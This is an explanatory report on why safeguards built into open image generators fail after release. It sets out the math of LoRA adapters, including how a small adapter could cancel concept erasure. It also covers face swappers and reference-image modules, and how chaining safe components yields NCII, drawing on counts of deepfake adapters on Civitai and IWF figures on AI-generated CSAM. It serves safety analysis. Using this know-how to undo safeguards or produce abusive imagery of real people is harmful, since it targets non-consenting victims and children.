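# Why training-time safeguards fail when harmful capability is added after release: evidence from open image generators

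## How open image generators work and how developers try to make them safe

An open image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture, and whose weights (the numbers a developer sets by training) anyone can download, run and change. The best known is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. People use such programs for illustration, design and research. Some also use them to make sexual images of real people without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers try to prevent this before release, mostly through training. But many users attach other files and programs to the released model, and these can add capabilities the developer left out.

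In one harmless case, an outsider restored a capability that a new version of Stable Diffusion had lost. Early users liked to add "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to their requests, naming a fantasy painter who publicly objected to the copying. The phrase stopped working when Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022. In 2023 someone with no connection to the company or the painter trained a LoRA, a small add-on file, to bring the style back, and posted it on Civitai, a website where people share models and add-ons. Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System After He Begs to Be Removed* quotes the maker's explanation that the name had been popular "and now it's mostly gone". He offered to delete the file if Rutkowski asked, but that would not have removed copies already downloaded.

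Stability AI had not removed Rutkowski's paintings from the training data. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed the loss to a new text encoder, the part that reads the request, whose training data contained fewer artists and celebrities. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits also played a part. The case is therefore not a clean test of deliberate removal. The company did filter sexual images from the data, and Mostaque explained why: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content). He also said that adding something to a trained model is much easier than taking it out, and told users who missed the artists to add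 them back by training the model further.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image diffusion model with three main parts: a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder. A user types a request, called a prompt, such as one for a photograph of a hermit crab using a soda can as its shell.

The text encoder splits the prompt into word fragments and turns each into a list of numbers. Together these lists form an embedding, $e$, which in the first versions of Stable Diffusion consists of 77 lists of 768 numbers each. The encoder has learned from a vast number of captioned pictures, so the embedding of "hermit crab" carries information about what hermit crabs look like. If a painter's name rarely appears in those captions, its embedding contains little that the rest of the system can use. This is Mostaque's explanation of what happened to Rutkowski.

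The denoising network does most of the drawing. During training, the developer takes a picture $x$, compresses it with the autoencoder's encoder $E$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t E(x) + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the picture remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes the noisy version, the step number and the caption's embedding, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e) \rVert^2$.

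To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs this process backwards, removing a little of the predicted noise at each pass. Early passes settle the layout, perhaps a bright shape on sand. Later ones fill in legs and the sheen of the metal. The prompt takes effect through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the picture draw on the words that bear on it. Many systems also run the network a second time with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions by a factor $s$:

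$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)]$$

A larger $s$ ties the picture more closely to the prompt.

The denoising network works on a compressed version of the picture, because working at full size would be too slow. The autoencoder converts between the two. In early Stable Diffusion, it compresses a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels from about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000. Once the denoising network has finished, the autoencoder's decoder expands the result into a full-size picture of the crab.

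Image generators can combine concepts that never appear together in their training data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, trained small diffusion models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing eyeglasses. The models then produced blond people in eyeglasses, though no training picture showed both. The researchers call this concept fusion, and it is why Mostaque would not have children and sexual content in one model, even if no training picture combined them.

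Newer generators divide the work in the same way. Black Forest Labs (2025) announced its FLUX.2 family in November 2025. The downloadable version, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion weights and uses a different kind of denoising network and a somewhat different training target. Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2 [dev]*, includes sample code with a prompt about a hermit crab. The code runs the denoising network and the autoencoder on the user's own graphics card, while a text encoder on another computer processes the prompt. The parts exchange only arrays of numbers, so anyone who has the files can replace a part or insert something between two parts.

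### What changes when the weights are public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes seven levels of access to a model, from models that no outsider can use to the free release of weights, data and code. The risk of misuse depends greatly on whose computer runs the model.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from April 2022, ran only on the company's own machines. This allowed several safeguards: OpenAI filtered prompts and finished pictures, made users register, suspended suspicious accounts and updated the system as problems came up (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*). Researchers still got some sexual content past these defences, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people.

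With open weights the developer loses those powers. Prompts never reach it, so it has nothing to filter and no account to suspend. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting websites can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a significant barrier for casual offenders, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere or keep an old one. Nor does the developer have any say in what people attach to the model or train into it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, write this last point as a formula. The developer releases a model $f_{\theta_e}$ with some concept erased, and a user turns it into

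$$f_{\theta'} = \mathcal{A}(f_{\theta_e}; \mathcal{D}_{\text{down}})$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is any further training and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{down}}$ is data of the user's choosing. The developer can test $f_{\theta_e}$ as long as it likes. It never sees $f_{\theta'}$.

The same freedom makes open weights valuable. Researchers can inspect the model, small firms can adapt it to purposes the developer never thought of, and users can keep private data on their own machines.

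### Where the safeguards sit

Dataset filtering happens before training starts. The developer removes pictures of a concept from the training data so that the model does not learn it. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs filtered out several categories of sexual content and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds CSAM and gets it taken down, to remove known abuse images. Filtering adds no component to the released files, so users cannot switch it off.

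In concept erasure, the developer edits the weights of a model that has already learned a concept so that it no longer produces the concept on request. The edits are usually to the denoising network, often to its cross-attention layers. Some methods retrain the network to steer its output away from the concept, while others compute the new weights directly.

Refusal tuning also changes the weights after the main training, as the developer trains the model further to decline certain requests. An image generator can't decline in words as a chatbot can, so it has to do so through the image it produces. The people who graded tests of FLUX.2 noted whether the model had ignored the prompt, cropped the image or obscured part of it. In practice, refusal tuning overlaps with concept erasure, and Black Forest Labs describes its later training as both inhibiting behaviours and suppressing concepts.

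These three are training-time safeguards, which the developer builds into the weights before release. A safety checker is a separate classifier, outside the three parts of the generator, that blocks a prompt or a finished picture. The developer runs it on a hosted service, but users run it on downloaded copies, and anyone who downloaded the first Stable Diffusion could trivially disable its checker, as Kamachee and colleagues point out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this as a weakness of open models in general. The licence of FLUX.2 [dev] requires users to run filters or review outputs by hand. Black Forest Labs may randomly check deployers it knows about, but these checks would miss someone who runs the model privately at home.

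### What users attach

An adapter, usually a LoRA, is a small file of weight changes that the program adds to the base model (the generator as its developer released it) when it runs. The changes apply mainly to the denoising network, and the user can remove the adapter or swap it for another. With an adapter trained on pictures of a particular pet crab, the prompt above would produce that crab in the can. Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect, but it changes the model's own weights and usually produces a complete new model instead of a small file.

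An identity module copies a person's appearance from a reference photo into a generated picture, without any training on that person. Some modules feed a numerical description of the face into the denoising network as it generates the picture, while others replace the face in the finished picture. Base models are also starting to include this function. FLUX.2 [dev], for example, accepts reference pictures of characters, objects and styles without an add-on.

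The remaining kind of add-on is a further processing step, which makes the generator part of a pipeline, where each model works on the output of the one before. One step may enlarge the picture, and another may repaint a region that the user has marked. Suppose a developer had removed every trace of soda cans from its base model. Even if that safeguard worked, a user could still get a picture of a crab with a soda can for a shell by generating a crab in a plain shell, marking the shell, and having a second model paint a can in its place.

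Developers seldom test how well their safeguards hold up when others modify a model after release. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs describes an outside firm's tests of its models and competitors' models. The firm used nearly 4,000 prompts, including requests to alter uploaded photos and to combine innocent elements into a forbidden picture. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the tests could not directly measure what happens after fine-tuning or with LoRAs attached. It expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power needed for such changes, which is plausible, but the tests do not show this.

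### Why image generators are the test case

Open language models raise the same problem, but a dangerous answer from a chatbot is normally one step towards a later harm. NCII and CSAM images are themselves the harm, and hotlines count them. The add-ons for image generators are also unusually visible. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's own figure of 446,000 adapters trained on its site in 2024. They also trace a supply chain that runs from a few developers and distribution websites to a much larger number of people who modify the models and build applications on them.

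A closed and an open image generator of similar power appeared within four months of each other, which allows a rough comparison. Within months of the release of Stable Diffusion, the open one, communities formed to make and share non-consensual images. This suggests that openness contributed to the misuse, but it was not the only difference between the generators, because Stable Diffusion had also learned from poorly filtered web data that contained pornography. "Nudifying" software had also already been spreading since 2017.

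The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM. The update is a review and relies on earlier publications for this finding.

Figures on adult victims are incomplete. Graphika, an analysis firm cited by Kamachee and colleagues, found that 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. In a survey by the child-protection group Thorn, cited by Kale and colleagues, 1 in 17 American teenagers reported having been the victim of a deepfake nude.

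The most quoted number on CSAM is the 26,385% rise in AI-generated abuse videos from 2024 to 2025, reported in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The count rose from 13 to 3,443. The percentage is so high because the starting count was so small, though 3,443 is a large number by itself. Images and videos together rose by 14% to 8,029, as the IWF reported in *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Its two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of stills must have fallen by roughly a third in 2025 while the number of videos grew. That fits the move from stills to video that IWF analysts say they saw as several open video generators came out. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* adds that the IWF's counts depend on where its analysts look and on what the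 public reports, so they do not measure how much material exists.

The fall in still images did not last. The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 (bdnews24.com, 2026, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*), after finding 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

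## Adapters: small weight files that teach a model new subjects

Most of the weights in an image generator are in matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes a list of numbers $x$, such as part of the prompt's embedding, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get a new list, $h = Wx$. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in every matrix. *LoRA* (2021) presents a way to train and store only a compact description of the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed the method for language models at Microsoft, but it applies to any network built from such matrices, and users of image generators adopted it.

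### The low-rank formula

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for one new task has a simple structure, even if it touches every number in $W$. The simplest possible change has rank 1. It is a column of numbers $b$ multiplied by a row of numbers $a$, and applied to an input it gives $b(a \cdot x)$. The row measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input, and the layer adds the column to its output in that proportion. A change of rank $r$ is the sum of $r$ such pairs. With the columns side by side in a matrix $B$ and the rows stacked in a matrix $A$, the adapted layer uses

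$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant that the maker chooses before training. Dividing by the rank $r$ reduces the need to readjust other settings when someone tries a different rank.

$W$ stays frozen during training. To teach an image generator a new subject, such as a pet crab, the adapter's maker shows it captioned pictures of the crab and adjusts only $A$ and $B$ to minimize the same noise-prediction error that the developer used. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as the developer released it. The learned changes are spread over many pairs in many layers, and it is hard to tell what any one pair does, though one might, for example, respond to the crab's name by pushing the picture towards its markings.

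The saving depends on the rank. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it holds $dk$ numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold $r(d+k)$. A matrix of 768 by 768 (768 being the length of the lists in early Stable Diffusion's prompt embeddings) holds 589,824 numbers. An adapter for it has these sizes:

| Rank | Numbers in $A$ and $B$ | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,536 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 6,144 | 1.0% |
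| 16 | 24,576 | 4.2% |
| 64 | 98,304 | 16.7% |

Adapters are smaller relative to larger matrices. GPT-3, the largest language model that Hu and colleagues adapted, has matrices 12,288 numbers wide, so a rank-4 adapter is less than a tenth of a percent of the matrix's size. They also adapted only two kinds of matrix, both in the attention layers. The file saved for each task fell from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fine-tuned models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) reports that more typical adapters are about 1–2% of the model's size.

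### Swapping and stacking

An adapter works by adding $BA$ to the base model's weight matrix $W$, so a program can subtract $BA$ to recover $W$. Adding a different $B'A'$ then gives the model a different speciality. Neither step involves any training. The only firm requirement is that the shapes match, so an adapter made for one family of base models won't fit another family with differently sized layers.

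Users can also load several adapters at once, each at a strength $s_i$ of their choosing:

$$W' = W + \sum_i s_i \frac{\alpha_i}{r_i} B_i A_i$$

At strength 0 an adapter does nothing, at 1 it makes the full change it was trained to make, and at 0.5 it makes half that change. Someone might load the pet crab adapter at full strength and a watercolour style adapter at half strength, even though different people made them independently and no one has trained the combination.

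Adapter weights can always be added together, but the resulting images may not be what the user wanted. *LoRAtorio* (2025) reports that a single adapter gives precise, high-quality results, but that quality drops rapidly when a user loads several together. *Contrastive Test-Time Composition of Multiple LoRA Models for Image Generation* (2024) describes an earlier method of combining adapters that, given one for a particular cat and one for a particular penguin, produced either two cats or two penguins, neither of which looked like the intended animal.

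Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SDO*, suspect that part of the trouble is geometric. Suppose the cat adapter needs to add 3 along some direction of a layer's output, and the penguin adapter needs to add −2 along the same direction. The sum is 1, which is wrong for both animals. If the penguin adapter had used a perpendicular direction, both changes would have survived. To measure the overlap between adapters $i$ and $j$, Wang and colleagues take the $K$ main directions in which each one writes, as the columns of matrices $U_i$ and $U_j$, and compute

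$$\rho_{ij} = \lVert U_i^\top U_j \rVert_F^2$$

which adds up the squares of all the entries in the product. It is 0 when the adapters share no direction and $K$ when they share all of them. Separately trained adapters have no reason to avoid each other's directions, and *LILAC* (2026) finds that adapters for different people do in fact overlap.

Wang and colleagues tested combinations of two to five adapters, each for a different character from the cartoon *The Flintstones*. When the adapters were simply added together, characters increasingly took on each other's features as the number grew. Their method changes the adapters before loading so that they overlap less, and it helped most with four or five characters. Other methods avoid adding the adapters together. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024) proposes alternating between adapters during denoising, or combining their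 separate predictions at each step, and *LILAC* activates one adapter per pass. Older methods were more cumbersome because, according to *SeqLoRA* (2026), some needed the training pictures of every subject at once, and others had to repeat an optimization for each new combination.

Interference between adapters limits how many a user can combine, but it is a poor safeguard. It is mildest with two adapters, which are enough to combine a subject with a style. It also hinders illustrators and storytellers, so researchers with good motives are working to remove it.

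### Why tests of the base model do not carry over

Suppose a developer has tested a model with weights $W$ and found that it never draws soda cans. A user then runs $W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a change the developer has never seen. Algebraically, $\Delta$ can make a large difference to what the model does even if its file is only a few percent of the model's size.

Take one layer, and let $x$ be the list of numbers that reaches it when the prompt mentions a soda can. After the safeguard, the output $Wx$ contains nothing that later layers could turn into a can. Now pick any other output $y$. A rank-1 change is enough to make the layer produce $y$ instead: let the row be $a = x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ and the column $b = y - Wx$. Then

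$$(W + ba)x = Wx + (y - Wx)\frac{x^\top x}{\lVert x \rVert^2} = y$$

So 1,536 numbers can replace the output of a matrix of 589,824 numbers for any one input, and an adapter of rank 16 can do so for 16 independent inputs at once. The size of the file therefore puts no useful limit on its effect. This doesn't prove that some adapter will bring back soda cans, because a picture depends on many layers over many passes, and the later layers may never have learned to draw a can.

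Users can also choose a higher rank. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA comes close to ordinary fine-tuning as the rank rises, and at full rank $W + \Delta$ can be any matrix of that shape. Only properties that hold for every possible setting of the weights, such as how many numbers the network outputs, are certain to survive every possible $\Delta$, so a model's failure to draw soda cans is not guaranteed to last.

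If $W_0$ stands for the weights before concept erasure or refusal tuning, and $S$ for the change that the safeguard made to them, the user ends up running

$$W_0 + S + \Delta$$

and nothing in this sum gives $S$ priority over $\Delta$. An adapter close to $-S$ would cancel the safeguard, which is one way of undoing erasure. Dataset filtering leaves no $S$ to cancel, so an adapter that restores a filtered concept has to bring it along from its own training pictures.

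Tests of the base model still give some information about how it will behave with an adapter attached. *LoRAtorio* found that when the prompt was unrelated to an adapter's subject, the picture's theme and composition stayed close to what the base model would have produced, though the style shifted. The adapters also changed the model's prediction for an empty prompt. Many systems use that prediction in every picture they make, so an adapter can affect a picture even when nobody asked for its subject. A developer can reasonably expect a model that passed its tests to behave much the same with a watercolour adapter attached. That expectation fails for adapters made to add the capability the developer tested for, and those are the ones that matter for misuse. Testing the model with a sample of existing adapters would tell the developer little about one that a user trains later.

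### One maker, many users

One could object that the problem is just fine-tuning, since training an adapter means collecting pictures and adjusting $A$ and $B$ until the error falls. If so, a developer could solve it by making its models hard to fine-tune, and would not need to treat run-time add-ons as a separate weakness.

Only the person who makes an adapter needs pictures and training software. The maker trains it once, and anyone who downloads the file can then use it. For downloaders, the model gains the capability when the program adds the adapter's update, $BA$, to the model's weights, $W$.

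*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. The models came from 2,804 accounts, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. This averages more than 5,000 downloads per uploader, although one person may account for many downloads. If a new safeguard made training ten times as expensive, the uploaders would bear the cost, and downloading a finished file would be as easy as before. Some uploaders would presumably give up, since half of them had shared only one model. Others look more committed, such as the account that had uploaded 975.

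Hawkins and colleagues report that, at the time of their study, training an adapter for a particular person could take as few as 20 pictures, a consumer-grade computer and about 15 minutes. They took these figures from makers' own descriptions and online tutorials, whose writers have some reason to make training sound easy, and did not train an adapter to check. Some of the most popular models used around 200 pictures. Even so, the order of magnitude is believable, and many private people have more than 20 pictures online.

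### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues call a model a deepfake variant if its apparent purpose is to depict an identifiable person, whether or not the pictures are sexual. They count all 34,439 "Celebrity" models as deepfake variants because an initial check showed that nearly all were intended to produce photorealistic pictures of real people. Four in five were tagged "LoRA". Not all the subjects were famous. More than 1,100 models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

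The researchers gathered 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux (the first generation of Black Forest Labs' models) from Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing all kinds of AI models. They left out rarely downloaded variants and checked the names and descriptions of the rest by hand. Just over 2,080 were deepfake variants, and 96.4% of those depicted women.

That 96% describes only the models labelled by hand, which are not a random sample of the nearly 35,000, though news reports and summaries can easily apply it to all of them. The larger set seems to lean the same way. Most of its models have no gender tag, but 6,883 were tagged "female" and 99 "male", and 97 of the hundred most downloaded depicted a woman.

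The study also shows that makers move quickly to a new base model. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By the end of the year, 29% of the Flux variants in the hand-labelled set were deepfake variants, compared with 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion ones. The gap also appeared within Civitai alone, where the figures were 35% and 11%. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Flux attracted makers because it produced better pictures and was cheap to adapt. Their only evidence is the timing, but their explanation is plausible. An adapter supplies the likeness and the base model supplies the realism, so a better base model makes the adapters built on it more useful. Adapters made for Stable Diffusion did not work with Flux, but this delayed makers by a few months at most.

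*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025; journal version in *Big Data & Society*, 2026) surveyed Civitai as a whole, collecting the records of 40.6 million user-posted pictures and 231,252 models. About 96% of the models were adapters. The site's "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people, appeared on 33,804 adapters, or 15% of the total. This is close to the count by Hawkins and colleagues, who used a different label. The agreement is reassuring about the size of the category, but both counts come from the same website at about the same time and must largely cover the same files.

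Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. After merging duplicates, they had 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. The method finds only people whom language models can identify, so it misses the private individuals who would have the least means to respond.

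Many users attach their adapters to a model other than the one the developer released. Wagner and Cetinic gave the one-word prompts "woman" and "man" to the ten most downloaded standalone models on Civitai, most of them fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. The women came out mostly nude and the men often in professional dress. Two of the original Stable Diffusion models showed a weaker bias. A developer's tests therefore reveal even less about what people run, because someone else has often changed the weights $W$ before an adapter is added. Wagner and Cetinic also conclude that cleaning up the base model's training data has limited effect on what happens afterwards, because makers train adapters on small collections that they mostly do not disclose.

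Civitai has since announced that it would remove all models of identifiable people, according to a 27 May 2025 update to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the University of Oxford's summary of the study by Hawkins and colleagues.

### From metadata to intent, and from intent to images

Both studies work mainly from metadata: names, tags, descriptions and download counts. Metadata is good evidence of whom a model is meant to depict, because a model named after a person has little other purpose, but it is weaker evidence of sexual intent. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". The 14.5% figure may overstate intent to make NCII, because "sexy" could mean a swimsuit. It may also be far too low, because Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags off. Some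 uploaders were still open about their intent. According to one description, the maker had trained the model on explicit pictures, so its output tended to be explicit too.

Adapter files sometimes contain information that their public pages lack, because training software can save the captions of the training pictures in the file. Wagner and Cetinic searched the 40,000 most downloaded models for these captions. Among the models with readable captions, about half had at least one tag from a sexual category, and 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualized depictions of minors. However, most makers caption their pictures with automatic taggers, many of which learned their vocabulary from an anime picture website that uses many sexual terms. An automatic tag shows what the tagger detected in a picture, sometimes wrongly, and is poor evidence of what the maker intended.

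None of this shows how many abusive images people made. A download may lead to no pictures or to thousands, and researchers cannot see what people generate on their own computers. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, to avoid adding to the harm, so they cannot say how realistic or how sexual the output of these models is. The 40 million pictures in the other study do not provide a count of abusive images either. The share that Civitai classed as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% at the end of 2024. This is useful evidence about the site's public galleries, but automatic classifiers, which wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men, did part of the sorting. And since the site did not allow users to post explicit pictures of real people, one would expect NCII to be missing from those galleries.

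The counts also cover only published adapters. Civitai counted 446,000 adapters that users trained on the site in 2024, but in January 2025 Wagner and Cetinic found only 221,304 there, including ones from earlier years and ones trained elsewhere. So at least half of the 2024 adapters were not on public view by then. Many were probably failed attempts that nobody kept. The others may depict anyone, and neither study could have counted them.

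## Face swapping, reference images and multi-step pipelines

An identity module, such as a face swapper, can put a particular person in a picture without an adapter trained on that person. It takes the person's likeness from a photo while the program runs, and one photo can be enough. Because no file named after the person appears on a model-sharing site, counts of "Celebrity" models on Civitai don't include this kind of use.

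### How a face swapper works

A face swap puts the face from a source picture into a target picture, which supplies the pose, expression, lighting and background. For example, the source could be a snapshot of Ana, a private person who appears in no training data, and the target could be a generated portrait of an astronaut.

The program first finds the face in each picture and lines the two up. A face-recognition network then turns Ana's face into an identity vector, a list of numbers that stays much the same when her pose or the lighting changes. Next, a generator draws a new face from Ana's vector and the astronaut's pose, expression and lighting. Finally, the program blends this face into the portrait so that the edges and skin tone match. Designs vary, but the review *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025) also lists detection, alignment and blending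 as key stages. According to *ID-Eraser* (2026), most modern swappers extract an identity from one face and inject it into another picture.

The base model doesn't need to have learned anything about Ana. It drew the astronaut before her photo entered the process. The recognition network learned from other people's photos how faces differ, and it can apply that to a face it has never processed. If the developer had deleted every match for Ana's name and face from the base model's training data, neither the astronaut nor the swap would look any different. The base model only supplies a face to replace, and the user could take that from an ordinary photo instead.

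The quality of the likeness depends on the swapper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, filmed 1,291 people and ran 14 publicly available methods on pairs of them. A recognition network then compared each swapped face with all the source faces. The closest match was the right person in 97% of cases with the best method and under 16% with the worst. Newer methods were not always better. A diffusion-based swapper from 2023 also scored below 16%, though one from 2024 reached 95%. Scores usually fell when the two pictures differed in pose, expression or lighting. The drop was less than two points for the best method and about ten for some others. Many swappers use a recognition network themselves, so a high score from another such network may overstate how closely the result would resemble the person in a friend's eyes.

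### Reference images in place of training

A face swapper changes only the face, and only after the picture exists. Reference-image conditioning works earlier, in the cross-attention layers where the prompt takes effect. In an ordinary layer of this kind, the program computes a query for each region of the picture, and a key and a value for each word of the prompt. With these in the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer's output is

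$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each region matches each word. The softmax turns a region's scores into shares that add up to 1, and the region receives a mixture of the values in those shares.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, added a second layer of the same kind beside each existing one. A separate network, which has learned from captioned pictures, summarizes the reference photo as a few lists of numbers. The new layer computes its own keys $K'$ and values $V'$ from these lists, and uses the same queries as before. The program then adds the two outputs:

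$$Z^{\text{new}} = \text{Attention}(Q,K,V) + \lambda\,\text{Attention}(Q,K',V')$$

The user chooses $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the photo has no effect and the system is exactly the base model. As $\lambda$ grows, the photo has more influence relative to the prompt.

Earlier modules passed the features of the photo and the prompt through the same layer. Ye and colleagues thought this lost detail because the layer's weights had learned to handle only text. When they trained both designs under the same conditions, the one with separate layers followed the reference photo more closely. Their module has about 22 million weights, but it matched the reference photo better than two models whose makers had retrained some 860 million weights for the purpose.

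A LoRA stores a person's likeness in its weights, so someone has to train a new file for each person. An identity module uses the same weights for everyone and takes a single photo of the person as input, so adding a person requires no further training. Ye and colleagues trained their module once, on about 10 million captioned pictures, with the base model frozen. It then worked without changes on three models that other people had fine-tuned from the same base.

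The first version was not good at faces. The researchers acknowledged that it could match a photo's content and style but could not reproduce a specific subject as consistently as methods that train on that subject. In *InstantID*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced this to the network that summarized the photo, which records broad features such as composition and colour. They replaced its output with a vector from a face-recognition network, and added a second network that uses the same vector and the rough position of the eyes, nose and mouth. They report that, with one photo, the result can match or surpass adapters trained on several photos, but they were judging their own system. Later papers are more critical. *HiFi-Portrait* (2025) argues that relying on one photo limits the likeness, and *From Open Loop to Closed Loop* (2026) finds that several modules of this type can lose the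 likeness when the prompt is complex. Both papers also present ways to improve it.

### Safe parts and the systems users build from them

Before release, a developer tests a model $M$ and makes a claim about it. Let $H$ be the set of pictures with some property of concern. The claim is that, for every prompt $p$ in the range that the tests cover,

$$M(p) \notin H$$

The user runs something else. With a face-recognition network $R$, a swapper $G$ and a reference photo $r$, the system is

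$$S(p, r) = G\big(M(p),\, R(r)\big)$$

Its output is not an output of $M$, so the developer's claim does not cover it, even if the claim is true and the tests were thorough.

In the astronaut example, the property of concern is that the picture shows Ana as an astronaut. Each part could pass a reasonable test:

| What is tested | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ask for Ana as an astronaut, by name, a thousand times | Astronauts, none of whom looks like Ana |
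| Recognition network | Give it Ana's photo | A list of numbers and no picture |
| Face swapper | Give it Ana's photo and a set of holiday snapshots | Ana on holiday, and no astronauts |
| Whole system | Ask for an astronaut and supply Ana's photo | Ana as an astronaut |

The property has two halves: the picture shows an astronaut ($A$) and the face is Ana's ($B$). The chance that the system produces it is

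$$P(S \in H) = P(M \in A)\cdot P(G \text{ adds } B \text{ and keeps } A \mid M \in A)$$

The developer measured $P(M \in H)$, which does not appear on the right-hand side and could be zero without changing either factor. If the base model draws an astronaut 95% of the time and the swapper works 97% of the time, the system succeeds in 92% of attempts.

The formula also shows which safeguards would still matter. If the base model could not draw astronauts, the first factor would be zero, and this system would fail unless the user added another part to supply the spacesuit. For NCII, removing sexual content from the training data would still matter because the swapper doesn't supply that content, whereas removing real people's names and faces would only remove what the swapper supplies anyway.

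Every working face swapper would fail a test of whether it can put a real person's face into a picture without that person's consent, which weakens the objection that this swapper passed only because its test was too easy. Even one that a film studio uses on a stunt performer who has agreed to it would fail, because consent is a fact about the person and cannot be determined from the picture. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *VETO* about concept erasure, which restricts what a model can depict in general, while consent concerns individual images.

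Developers could test whole systems instead. This would be worthwhile for common combinations, but testing all of them would be difficult because there are so many. Choosing one each from ten base models, 14 face swappers and a thousand adapters gives 140,000 possible systems, and changes to settings and newly released parts add more.

The argument applies beyond faces. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) formalized it for any set of models that a person can query in turn, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They found that combinations often succeeded where each model alone mostly failed, and that success tended to rise with the quality of both the weaker and the stronger model.

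### When the argument fails

The composition argument shows that a claim about the base model does not carry over to the whole system. Some dangerous systems may still be impossible to build, depending on whether users can get the other parts and how well those parts work.

A pipeline works less well if one of its components is poor. With the worst face swapper in the benchmark, the same calculation gives about 15% instead of 92%. This does little to stop a patient user, who can try again with other pictures, and it doesn't affect anyone who downloads a better swapper. Weak components were a real limit in the early years of face swapping, but several public methods now exceed 90%, so only people who choose a poor one are still limited.

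A part may also be scarce because few people can train it. Wang and colleagues trained their identity module on about 60 million pictures with 48 data-centre graphics cards, which is beyond most hobbyists. If nobody with such resources had published one, users would have had to keep training a separate file for each person. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them for free. Modules can become scarce again for a while when a new base model comes out, because a module that works through cross-attention fits only models with the same internal layout. Face swappers don't have this restriction because they work on any finished picture.

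The last exception, and the most important in practice, is that someone may control one part of the pipeline. If the only good face swapper ran on a company's servers, the company could check what users upload and refuse some requests. This safeguard works only if the company uses it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that in December 2025 users of X made thousands of sexualized pictures of women and girls with the platform's own hosted chatbot, without adding any components to it.

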